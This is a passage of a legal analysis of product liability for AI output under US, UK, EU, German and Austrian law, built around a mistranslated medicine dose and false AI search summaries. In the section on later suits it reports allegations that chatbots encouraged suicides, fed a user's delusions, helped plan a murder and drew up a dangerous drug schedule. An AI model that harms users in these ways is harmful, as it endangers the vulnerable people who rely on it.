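The main authority against the patient is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied California law. In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text.

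The court said that a book as a physical object may be a product, but the ideas and expression in it are not. It feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing ideas. The claimants proposed limiting such liability to books that give instructions for dangerous physical activities, but the judges saw no workable way to distinguish a book on how to exercise from a book on how to live well. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check its books for accuracy.

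The claimants' better argument rested on four decisions that had treated aeronautical charts as products, all involving Jeppesen, a company that turned the government's landing procedures into charts for pilots. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the words and figures on a chart for Las Vegas were correct, but two drawings seemed to share a scale when their scales differed by a factor of five. The chart was meant to convert written data into a picture that a pilot could grasp at once, and it did that badly. *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) extended liability to a chart that Jeppesen had made from a faulty government procedure.

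The *Winter* judges accepted these decisions but distinguished them. They reasoned that a chart is a technical tool, most like a compass, which can injure someone by leading him over a cliff as well as by exploding in his hand. The encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. They suggested that a chart might also be compared to "[c]omputer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

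That remark did not affect the outcome, and the judges were thinking of the software of 1991, but it fits the dosage example well. A translation app's one function is to carry a text's meaning into another language. Like Jeppesen, its provider converts someone else's information into a form the user can act on. The patient wanted the instruction already on the box, not ideas from the provider.

Another chart case, *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), gives the provider a good reply. The court stressed that the company mass-produced its charts, and contrasted them with data supplied through an individually tailored service. The provider can argue that a translation is more like the tailored service, because a language model writes each one for a single user on request. The patient would have to argue that the product is the app, which millions of people receive in the same form, and that the translation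 is only the app's output.

AI summaries are closer to the encyclopedia. The model selects material from several pages and writes an explanation in prose, which readers use much like a reference book. *Winter* would therefore be a greater obstacle for someone who followed a summary's dangerous health advice than it is for the patient. The ruling that ideas are not products did not depend on who wrote the book. Putnam only distributed another firm's text, whereas a search company's own system writes the summary, but that difference mainly concerns the publisher's duty to check.

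### The ruling on Character.AI

No appeal court seems to have decided whether a language model's output counts as a product, like the charts, or not, like the book. The best-known trial-court ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the federal court in Orlando. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 she allowed most of it to continue.

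Conway held that Character.AI counts as a product to the extent that Garcia was complaining about flaws in the app itself, and not about "ideas or expressions" in it (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Some of Garcia's complaints concerned what the characters said, including sexual remarks and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the company's choices not to confirm users' ages, to offer no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and to give the characters human mannerisms. In Conway's view, the alleged design defects had made the conversations possible, even if the conversations did the harm.

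She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court treated a ride-hailing app as a product. The claimant blamed the app for distracting the driver who hit him. He did not complain about any information in the app.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. The company said the amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the company had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*), and she declined to hold at that stage that they are. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory.

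Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so the court assumed that the claimant's allegations were true and asked only whether they could support a claim. It did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death. Tran therefore overstates the ruling in writing that the court resolved the case cleanly as a design defect. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raised the possibility that early wins like this would give claimants false hope. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered the design and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

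Garcia also alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing infrastructure for Character.AI, and Conway allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. A component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective, or if the company was substantially involved in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Many small translation apps run on a larger company's model. An injured user could try to sue that company too, but would need evidence that it did more than sell general access to the model.

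### Later suits against OpenAI

Claimants have since brought many similar cases, mostly against OpenAI in California. The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, sued in August 2025 over his suicide, alleging defective design and inadequate warnings as well as negligence. Another mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October 2026 the claimants' lawyers announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). A further complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions and helped her plan her husband's murder, and that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

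Tran explains that claimants prefer to plead product defects because a complaint about speech would face defenses under the First Amendment and perhaps Section 230. A design claim focuses instead on what the company built.

The suit closest to the dosage example was brought by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by drawing up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The alleged danger is the content of an answer about doses rather than a long emotional relationship with a chatbot, so a ruling on whether that answer can make ChatGPT a defective product would bear much more directly on the dosage example than *Garcia* does. None of these later suits appears to have produced a ruling on this point so far.

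### From a chatbot's design to one wrong sentence

*Garcia* fits poorly with a claim about a single mistake. The features that Conway listed were present whatever the characters said, and a plaintiff can explain the danger of having no age check without quoting any conversation. The patient was injured by one false sentence, and she would have had no complaint about the app's design if it had translated the label correctly. A provider will therefore argue that her claim concerns information, however she words it, and that *Winter* applies.

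She can answer that the same argument would apply to a faulty compass, which also does harm only when it gives a false reading, yet nobody would call that reading an idea. To show a design defect, she should have to identify a feature of the app that made dangerous errors more likely or harder to notice, and a change that would have helped across many uses. Saying only that the translation should have been right does not identify a design defect.

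Several features of a translation app could meet that test. The app might treat a medicine label like any other text, without checking that numbers and time expressions match in the two languages. It might show a translation into a language it handles badly just as it shows one into Spanish, with no sign that it is less reliable. It might replace the original words, so that a pharmacist or relative looking at the phone cannot compare the two versions. Or it might always produce a translation, even from a blurred photograph, instead of asking for a clearer one.

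Someone misled by a search summary could point to the same missing precautions as in a negligence claim, such as checking its figures against the cited page or withholding summaries on medicines. They could also criticize the layout, which puts the answer above the official source.

Each proposal must pass the risk-utility test. Comparing doses seems the most promising, because it is narrow and an expert can measure how many errors it catches. Switching off translation for all medical text would prevent more errors, but users would give up much more. The patient must also show that the proposed change would have caught the error that harmed her. A check for altered numbers alone might miss "every second day" becoming "twice a day", since neither phrase contains a digit.

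The free-speech objection also seems weaker for translation. The *Winter* judges protected authors who might otherwise stay silent, and a duty to check doses would hardly deter anyone from expressing an opinion. The objection is stronger for summaries on politics or history. A court could avoid most of this problem by limiting strict liability to functional output that causes physical injury, although the *Winter* judges refused to draw a similar line for books.

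### The economic loss rule

The taxpayer in the deadline example would lose an American product liability claim even if the court treated the AI summary as a product. American product liability law covers bodily injury, damage to property other than the product itself, and financial losses that follow from either. Under the economic loss rule, it generally does not cover purely financial losses.

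The US Supreme Court gave the standard explanation for this rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case in which defective turbines had damaged only themselves. It held that a product's failure to perform as hoped is a matter for contract and warranty law, where the parties can agree on a price for the risk. That reasoning fits free tools poorly, because their users had no chance to bargain for a better promise. Courts apply the rule anyway, partly because they fear unlimited claims, which is also why they limit liability for negligence.

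Suppose a faulty AI summary leads a grower to use the wrong herbicide, which kills 20,000 euros' worth of grapevines, and leads a taxpayer to file an appeal too late, which loses him a 20,000-euro refund. The grower has suffered the kind of damage that product liability covers, because the vines are property. The taxpayer's loss is purely financial, so he is left with a claim for negligent misrepresentation. On such claims, *Winter* cites a decision against investors who had relied on inaccurate financial publications. The roofing firm's lost orders are also a purely financial loss, and its claim belongs to defamation.

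### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could replace this patchwork with the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. As introduced, the bill also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it might help the taxpayer and the roofing firm where the common law of products does not.

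Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill. If Congress does not enact it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is leaving the Senate. In 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*), but their main concern was cyberattacks by AI agents.

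Tran reports that the White House's framework of 20 March 2026 recommends that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Even if Congress adopted that rule, it should not affect the patient, who used the app lawfully and for its intended purpose. Tran is concerned with harder cases, in which a user's own conduct shapes the output and it is unclear how much of the harm comes from the design.

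### "Goods" under the British Act

In Britain, the wording of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is an obstacle to treating an AI answer as a product. Part 1 of the Act imposes strict liability for defective products and defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components of other goods. The Act's definition of goods includes substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles, but doesn't mention software.

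Whittaker reports that the UKJT, the taskforce behind the July 2026 statement on AI harms, considers software alone unlikely to be goods under the Act, although the Act can apply when a company builds AI into a physical product such as a robot. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, also reads the statement as limiting the Act to tangible products. This view is consistent with a remark in *St Albans v ICL* (1996), where an English appeal judge thought that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program by itself was not. However, the case was about contracts, and the decision did not depend on the remark.

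Oddly, a translation user's rights under the Act may depend on how she got the software. If the patient had bought a pocket translator, the device would be goods, and a dangerous error in its built-in software could make it defective. If she had downloaded the same software free, she would probably have no claim. An app that came installed on her new phone would fall between these two cases, especially if the translation took place on a distant server. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) warned of such arbitrary outcomes for self-driving cars.

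The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on reform on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. According to its *Product liability*, the provisional proposals would extend the definition of a product to software and AI systems, and would treat digital delivery as supply. If a claimant faced exceptional difficulty in obtaining evidence, a court could presume a defect unless the defendant disproved it.

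If Parliament adopted those changes, the patient's claim would no longer fail just because the translation app was not a physical object. She would still have to prove a defect, meaning the app was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. She could compare her case with the English decision in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. The judge held that the infected blood was defective. He also rejected the defence for defects that scientific knowledge could not reveal, because the authorities already knew of the risk.

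A language model's errors are similar, since the provider knows some translations will be wrong but cannot identify all of them in advance. The comparison has two weaknesses. The public in the blood case had received no warning, whereas translation providers usually publish one. In later cases about artificial hips, English judges have also been more willing to weigh a product's benefits and the difficulty of avoiding the risk.

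The taxpayer would gain nothing, because the Law Commission's main proposals do not extend to pure economic loss. The Act compensates for personal injury, including mental harm, and for some property damage. The proposals include a new framework for psychiatric harm and compensation for lost or corrupted data. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Until it does, people in Britain injured by a free app will usually have to prove negligence. Even if an AI system counts as a product, it is unclear whether a false sentence can make it defective. The EU faces the same difficulty with its new directive, which covers software but excludes information.

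## The EU's new product liability directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly counts software as a product, so in the EU the patient in the dosage example would not have to argue that an app resembles a physical object. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless.

The patient could not sue under the Directive itself, because it requires member states to pass laws and does not bind companies directly. But under article 3 those laws generally cannot be stricter or more lenient than the Directive, so the Directive's wording largely determines her claim in Germany, France or Austria. The Directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and no court has yet decided a claim under its rules.

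### Free software as a product

Article 4(1) defines a product as any movable thing, including software. The recitals in the Directive's preamble help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Recital 13 lists applications and AI systems as examples of software, and treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. In Britain, the patient's rights may depend on whether she bought a pocket translator or downloaded an app, but both are products under the Directive.

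The directive can cover free products, because article 4(7) includes any commercial supply, paid or unpaid. Recital 26 gives the example of products that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign, which still has a business character. A free translator that attracts buyers for a paid version is clearly supplied commercially, and so is a search page that carries advertisements.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, such software has openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on. The best-known free translators and search engines keep their code closed, so they do not qualify. A volunteer who publishes an offline translation program on a public repository would usually be exempt. He would lose the exemption if he charged for the program, or if he used users' personal data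 for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company built his program into its own commercial app, an injured user could, under recital 15, sue the company but not the volunteer for a defect in the program.

Liability is less clear when a company gives away an open language model to win customers for its paid services. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian entrepreneur who builds his own software, considers a similar question in *Neue Produkthaftung*. He thinks, though he is not certain, that the business context of a free download matters more than the fact that it is free. The wording of recital 26 supports this view.

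### Products and services

A provider can still argue that it supplies a service, because recital 17 excludes services as such. This argument succeeded in the Hangzhou chatbot case, but it is harder to make in the EU, where recital 13 counts even "software-as-a-service" (programs that users reach over the internet) as a product.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) is the fullest attempt to distinguish software products from services. The institute (ELI), an independent association of lawyers and scholars, proposes asking who is really using the software. Someone who drives her own car uses a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service. To identify the user, ELI suggests asking who chose the software over other means, who decides when to run it, who enters the input, and who is first to check the output.

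The patient chose the app, opened it and photographed the label, and nobody at the provider saw the translation before she did. The app is therefore a product on all four counts, even though she could not check the result. ELI reaches the same conclusion about a skin-cancer app that wrongly tells its user not to worry.

AI summaries are harder to classify. In ELI's example, a person who asks a chatbot to find a restaurant is using software, but if the person consults a restaurant-rating company that runs a chatbot in the background, the company is the user. An AI summary resembles the first case because the reader types the query and is the first to see the answer. It also resembles the second, because the search company decides whether to use a language model, and readers of Google's results cannot turn the feature off.

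If a court treated the summary as a service, the search company might still be liable for the software behind it. Under articles 4(9) and 4(10)(c), a company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer, and it can put that product into service without selling it. ELI relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. One hospital had made a defective fluid, and another run by the same operator had used it in treating a patient. The court accepted that the fluid had been put into circulation. ELI warns that the court might not extend this reasoning to software that is closely interwoven with a service.

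### The horseradish case

Even if the translation app is a product, the provider can make the stronger objection that the patient's injury came from a sentence, which is information. According to recital 13, "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

The recital closely follows a ruling about a home remedy. On 31 December 2016, a daily advice column in a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The columnist, who had expertise in herbal medicine, told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021).

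The claimant lost in two Austrian courts. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a physical copy of a newspaper containing an inaccurate health tip could be a defective product (the question appears in *VI v KRONE* (2021), a note by the London barristers' chambers 2TG). The Court of Justice ruled on 10 June 2021 that it could not.

The court reasoned that a defect must lie in characteristics inherent to the product, such as its presentation or its use. The advice concerned horseradish and did not relate to the newspaper's presentation or use. The court classified the advice as a service and the paper as its medium. The 1985 directive did not cover services, so it did not make the publisher, printer or author strictly liable. The Court of Justice left open whether the reader could recover on another basis, such as fault.

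Scholars have mostly accepted the result. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, derives from it the general rule that harmful content does not make its medium defective. *Product Liability for Information products*, a case note in the European Review of Private Law, also considers the result correct but finds some of the court's arguments unpersuasive.

### Whether a translation is only information

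The case closely resembles the dosage example. In both, one wrong expression of time made a harmless treatment injurious, and the injured person applied it herself. The provider can argue that a translation in its app is like the column in the newspaper.

The provider can also cite recital 16, which makes an exception for digital manufacturing files, which control machines such as 3D printers. On this reading, the Directive covers digital content that affects the physical world through a machine, but not text that affects it through a reader's decision. For example, a file that made an automatic dispenser release too many tablets might count as a product, but a sentence that persuaded someone to swallow too many would not.

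The patient can answer that nothing was wrong with the newspaper itself, which printed exactly what the columnist had written, but her app changed what the label said. Translating is the app's only function, so the error came from an inherent characteristic of the product, as the *KRONE* court required. Recital 13's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, which all exist before anyone opens them, whereas her translation did not exist until the software produced it.

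Other recitals support her view. Recital 17 gives the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a product component, although the data harm nobody until a driver acts on them. Recital 33 deals with smoke alarms, whose failure is dangerous because people are not warned of a fire. If the Directive excluded all output that a person must read or hear, the skin-cancer app would escape strict liability, as would much of the AI software that recital 13 expressly includes.

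ELI sides with the patient and explains why through variations on the horseradish example. In the first, a social media platform shows a user someone else's recipe, which says eight hours instead of eight minutes. The platform only displays the recipe, so it deserves the same protection as a newspaper. In another, an AI system writes the recipe itself from various sources and gets the time wrong. ELI would hold the platform liable because the system's own function caused the injury. It would also allow for liability where the system only selected the one faulty recipe from many correct ones, because someone had wrongly trained it to prefer the longest treatment time. This last claim is less secure because it depends on extending *Veedfald*.

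This distinction works well for translation. If the app turns "every second day" into "twice a day", it has generated the error. If the pharmacist's label already had the wrong dose and the app translated it faithfully, the provider should not be liable. AI summaries are more difficult because they often mix generated and displayed content. A summary has generated a falsehood if it gives a higher dose of a medicine than its cited page, but has only displayed one if it quotes a wrong dose word for word. It is unclear from ELI's examples which category applies when the model paraphrases a wrong page. The model produced the wording, but the mistake came from the page, and a court might ask whether the system should have detected that other pages disagreed.

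ELI's view carries weight because its earlier drafts influenced the Directive, but ELI presents the test as tentative and the Court of Justice may reject it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, who co-wrote the ELI text, had expressed doubts a year earlier in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (2025). She welcomed the inclusion of software but found the Directive less conclusive about generative AI, and thought courts would have to work out case by case how a general-purpose model fits into the Directive.

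The patient has the better argument. Manufacturers are liable for defects even when they are not at fault, largely because they can test a product before releasing it to strangers. That reason applies to a translation app but hardly at all to a columnist. The provider's reading has the advantage of treating a human translator and a machine alike when they make the same mistake. National parliaments cannot settle the question because they may not depart from the Directive's definition of a product. It will remain open until a national court refers a case to the Court of Justice.

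### How safe a translator must be

Under article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 makes this an objective test, based on what the public at large may expect. The test concerns safety rather than usefulness, so a clumsy translation of a poem is not a defective product.

The Directive does not divide defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects, as American law does. ELI thinks a claimant need not examine the code or show that the company could have written it differently, because the court can look at how the software behaves. The patient would then not have to identify a safer alternative design. But lawyers still dispute whether European courts may weigh a product's benefits against its risks. If they may, the cost of checking doses would matter again.

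Several of the circumstances in article 7(2) favour her. The court must consider how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and the specific needs of its intended users. People can be expected to photograph medicine labels with a translation app, and most users of such an app cannot read the original. A term telling them not to use it for medical texts would not by itself rule out a defect, because recital 31 treats misuse as foreseeable when it is not unreasonable in the circumstances.

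Under the same recital, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by attaching a warning, or avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A notice that AI can make mistakes may lower the public's expectations of a translated restaurant menu, but it should not entitle the provider to release an app that often gets medicine doses wrong. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so the provider cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody programmed the wrong sentence.

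Not every harmful mistake is a defect. ELI points out that some software errors are unavoidable and that the public may not expect absolute safety. If an app translates 99,999 labels correctly and one wrongly, a court could decide that the app is as safe as people are entitled to expect. It could also decide that no translator should quadruple a dose without any indication that the translation is uncertain. The Court of Justice can interpret the test, but national judges will set the threshold in each case, and they may set it differently.

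Under recital 30, a court may find a product defective without examining it if another product in the same production series has already been proven defective. The drafters had pacemakers and similar devices in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to an app, because everyone who uses one version runs the same model. If another claimant had already proved that this version confuses "every second day" with "twice a day", the patient could rely on that finding. Under article 7(3), the release of a better version later would not by itself make the earlier one defective.

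The test suits general chatbots less well. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell doubts that courts can easily identify the foreseeable use of a model that does almost anything, or the level of safety people may expect of it. She cites a proposal to judge such systems by how well the company monitors them for unexpected output, which would make the test similar to negligence. A translation app avoids much of this problem because its purpose is clear.

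Under article 11(1)(e), the manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The provider would find this hard to prove, because researchers have published error rates for medical translations for years and recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not to what the provider knew.

### Which losses the Directive covers

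Article 6(1) lists only three kinds of recoverable harm: death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the claimant does not use professionally. Article 6(2) entitles someone who has suffered one of these to compensation for all the resulting financial losses. She can also claim for pain and suffering to the extent that national law allows.

The Directive clearly covers the patient's kidney damage. If she lost 20,000 euros in wages while in hospital, she could recover that as well as her medical costs. The taxpayer in the deadline example also lost 20,000 euros, but not because of an injury or damaged property. Under recital 24, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, so he recovers nothing under the Directive even if the summary was a defective product. ELI says the same of people who lose money through faulty investment software.

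The roofing firm in the false-accusation example has no claim under the directive. Article 5(1) allows only natural persons to claim, which excludes a company. An owner who trades in his own name can meet that requirement, but his claim would still fail because article 6 does not cover damage to reputation or lost orders.

Psychological illness is one possible exception for both men. The Directive's definition of personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Recital 21 describes this as a certified condition that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy, so ordinary anger or worry is not enough. If the false accusation caused the roofer clinical depression, he could claim for that illness even if he had never used the search engine. He would still have to persuade a court that a false statement about a business makes a search tool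 unsafe, which would be a hard argument to win.

Claimants can recover less for property damage than in the United States. A commercial grower whose vines die because an AI summary named the wrong herbicide could bring an American product claim. In the EU, article 6(1)(b) excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so only an amateur gardener, or someone who uses the vines partly for himself, could recover. For those who qualify, the Directive removes the old rule that made claimants bear the first 500 euros of property damage. Article 15 also prohibits national ceilings on liability. Germany's previous act capped a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from one defect at 85 million euros, a limit that an error in a very widely used app could conceivably reach.

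Anyone the Directive does not cover keeps any claim they have under national contract or negligence law, because article 2(4) preserves those claims. The EU has not harmonised them. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of them easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal.

### Which company is liable

The main defendant under article 8(1) is the manufacturer. This includes the developer and, under article 4(10), any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. A provider cannot avoid liability by arguing that it only put its brand on translation software made by another company.

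Many small translation apps send the user's text to a larger company's language model. The patient could sue the app's provider for a defect in the model, since a manufacturer is liable for the components it integrates. She could also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the app defective. The developer has a defence under article 11(1)(f) if the defect came from the app's design or from the instructions the app's provider gave the developer. For example, if the provider had instructed the model to shorten every translation, the developer could blame that instruction for a missing dose. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell adds that a company that retrains a general model for its own purpose may modify it enough to become a manufacturer itself. Where both companies are liable, article 12(1) lets the patient recover full compensation from either.

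If the manufacturer is outside the EU, article 8 also makes the importer and any authorised representative in the EU liable, so a European user does not have to rely on suing in California. An app store might also be liable, but only if the injured person asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU and it fails to do so within a month. Article 8(3) and (4) set this rule for distributors and some online marketplaces.

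A hospital that hands out an app's translation is not a manufacturer. ELI treats software that a hospital uses on patients as a product when assessing the developer's liability and as part of a service when assessing the hospital's. The hospital's carelessness would not reduce what the app's provider owes the patient, because article 13(1) forbids reducing a manufacturer's liability because of a third party's act or omission. The patient's own carelessness can reduce it under article 13(2). The patient must still show that the defect caused her injury even though a person decided to act on the output. ELI notes that each country's law of causation governs that question. Articles 9 and 10 ease the burden of proof.

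### Services launched before the deadline

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026" (article 2(1)). The 1985 directive continues to apply to products introduced "before that date" (article 21). Read literally, neither provision covers products introduced on 9 December itself, although recital 63 suggests that the new rules begin that day.

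The bigger problem is that Google Translate is 20 years old. Article 4(8) defines placing on the market as the first supply of a product in the EU, and the date of the injury is irrelevant. Suppose the patient's app launched in 2020, switched to a new language model in January 2027 and mistranslated her label that March. If the updated app still counts as the product launched in 2020, the old law applies. She would then have to argue that software alone was already a product under the old law, which did not mention it, and *KRONE* would bind the court directly.

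She can avoid the old law if the new model was a substantial modification. When an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a product, Recital 40 treats the product as newly placed on the market at that moment. Article 4(18) applies the threshold in product safety rules if there is one. Otherwise, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

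Correcting a few words in the menus would meet neither condition. Replacing the whole translation engine might meet both, but the provider could reasonably reply that it always planned to upgrade the model and that the new one makes fewer mistakes. The patient could answer that the nature of the hazard has changed even if there are fewer errors, because older systems often made obvious mistakes, while a language model's mistakes tend to be fluent and hard to notice. If a court rejected the patient's argument, a provider that only ever made its service safer could remain under the 1985 rules, which would be an odd result.

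Someone who downloads a translation app in 2027 can also argue that her copy is a new product, even if the app was first released earlier. EU product law normally dates each physical item separately, so a kettle sold in 2027 is a new product even if it was designed in 2020. The Directive does not settle whether each download counts in the same way, and the argument is weaker for a search engine because the user receives no copy.

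Under article 4(5), software also remains within its manufacturer's control after launch for as long as the company can supply updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but under article 11(2) a software maker cannot do so if the defect came from an update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety. The provider of an app that translated doses correctly in 2027 but began to confuse them after an update in 2029 would still be liable. Continued control does not bring an old service under the Directive, because article 2(1) depends only on when the product reached the market.

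The rule on missing updates was written mainly for cybersecurity, as recital 51 shows, and the Directive imposes no general duty to issue updates. But the rule's wording is broad enough to cover a provider that learns of a dangerous mistranslation and doesn't correct it.

Claimants must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company (article 16). The launch date also matters, because the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to emerge, unless the claimant has already sued (article 17). A substantial modification restarts the ten years but an ordinary update does not, which gives providers another reason to describe each new version as a routine improvement. If a translator launches in January 2027 and is never substantially modified, someone it injures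 in February 2037 may have no claim under the Directive.

### National laws in Germany and Austria

Member states have to bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026 (article 22). Germany has done so with a new Product Liability Act, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October and the Federal Law Gazette published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The act completely replaces the old one, as the law professor Gerhard Wagner explained to the parliamentary committee examining the bill (Wagner, in *Stellungnahme Wagner*). From 9 December, it covers apps and AI systems and lets consumers claim for lost data (Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

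Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and consultation ended on 12 November. By 4 December, Januschewsky had found no government bill or record of a vote on parliament's website. The draft would replace the Austrian act of 1988 and apply to products that reach the market after 8 December. This would close the one-day gap in the Directive's wording.

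Until Austria legislates, an Austrian patient is in a weaker position than a German one. A directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so she cannot rely on it against the app's provider. Austrian judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but the 1988 act defines a product as a movable physical thing, which is hard to read as including software. She might instead sue the Austrian state. Since *Francovich* (1991), people can claim compensation from a member state that fails to implement a directive in time, if the directive was meant to give them rights and the failure caused their loss. She would have to prove that she would have won against the provider under the Directive, so the court would still have to consider whether a translation is information.

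## Whether an AI summary is the provider's own statement in German and EU law

The roofing firm in the false-accusation example has no claim under the Directive, but German courts protect a company's reputation under section 823(1) of the Civil Code. Under section 1004, they can order an infringer to stop even if it was not at fault. The search company will first argue that it made no statement about the firm and only displayed what other websites contain. This defence matters because EU and German law are far more lenient towards companies that pass on other people's content than towards authors.

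### Hosting immunity

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022, protects services that store information at a user's request. A social network, for example, is not liable for an illegal post if it doesn't know about the post or removes it promptly after finding out. In a claim for damages, the network also loses protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 prohibits imposing a general duty on the network to monitor everything it stores.

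The protection covers only information from users, and Recital 18 expressly excludes information that the service itself provides. Article 6(4) also lets courts order a protected service to end or prevent an infringement, so the immunity is less of an obstacle to having a false statement removed than to claiming damages.

Search engines fit this scheme badly because the owner of a web page does not ask Google to store it. Under recital 28, courts must classify search engines case by case. German courts had already developed their own rules for search engines before the Act applied.

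### Search results and autocomplete

A German court first asks whether the defendant caused the infringement itself or only contributed to someone else's. A direct infringer must stop even if it was not careless, while an indirect infringer is liable only if it failed to make reasonable checks.

In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated Google as an indirect infringer for its ordinary search results. It reasoned that nobody could make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a duty to vet every page would threaten their existence. A search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and cannot investigate what they claim. The search engine therefore has to act only after it receives specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance.

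The same court had been somewhat stricter about autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a query. In a 2013 case, Google had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. The judges held that these suggestions were Google's own content, because its software had formed the word combinations from other users' queries. But they expected Google to act only once it knew of a possible infringement.

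In 2024 a lower court, the Kiel Regional Court, went further and held the operator of a business-information website directly liable for a false entry, even though no employee had seen it. The site had automatically matched an official notice to the wrong company, and so announced that a solvent firm faced deletion from the register for lack of assets.

### The false accusations in the Munich case

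The Munich Regional Court I applied these rules to an AI Overview on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The judgment was the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for a defamatory overview, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the name of a publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete suggested after the shop's name. The overview gave the answer yes and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It included allegations that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed its name to make itself hard to trace. It also contained advice not to pay unjustified bills and to find a lawyer. A second search on 26 January produced a similar answer,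 with a new allegation about bills for "premium gold packages" after telephone calls.

Both overviews tied the publisher to firms it had no connection with. They cited an article in which a law firm warned about a different business. The article did not mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those firms. The mistake was much the same as in the false-accusation example.

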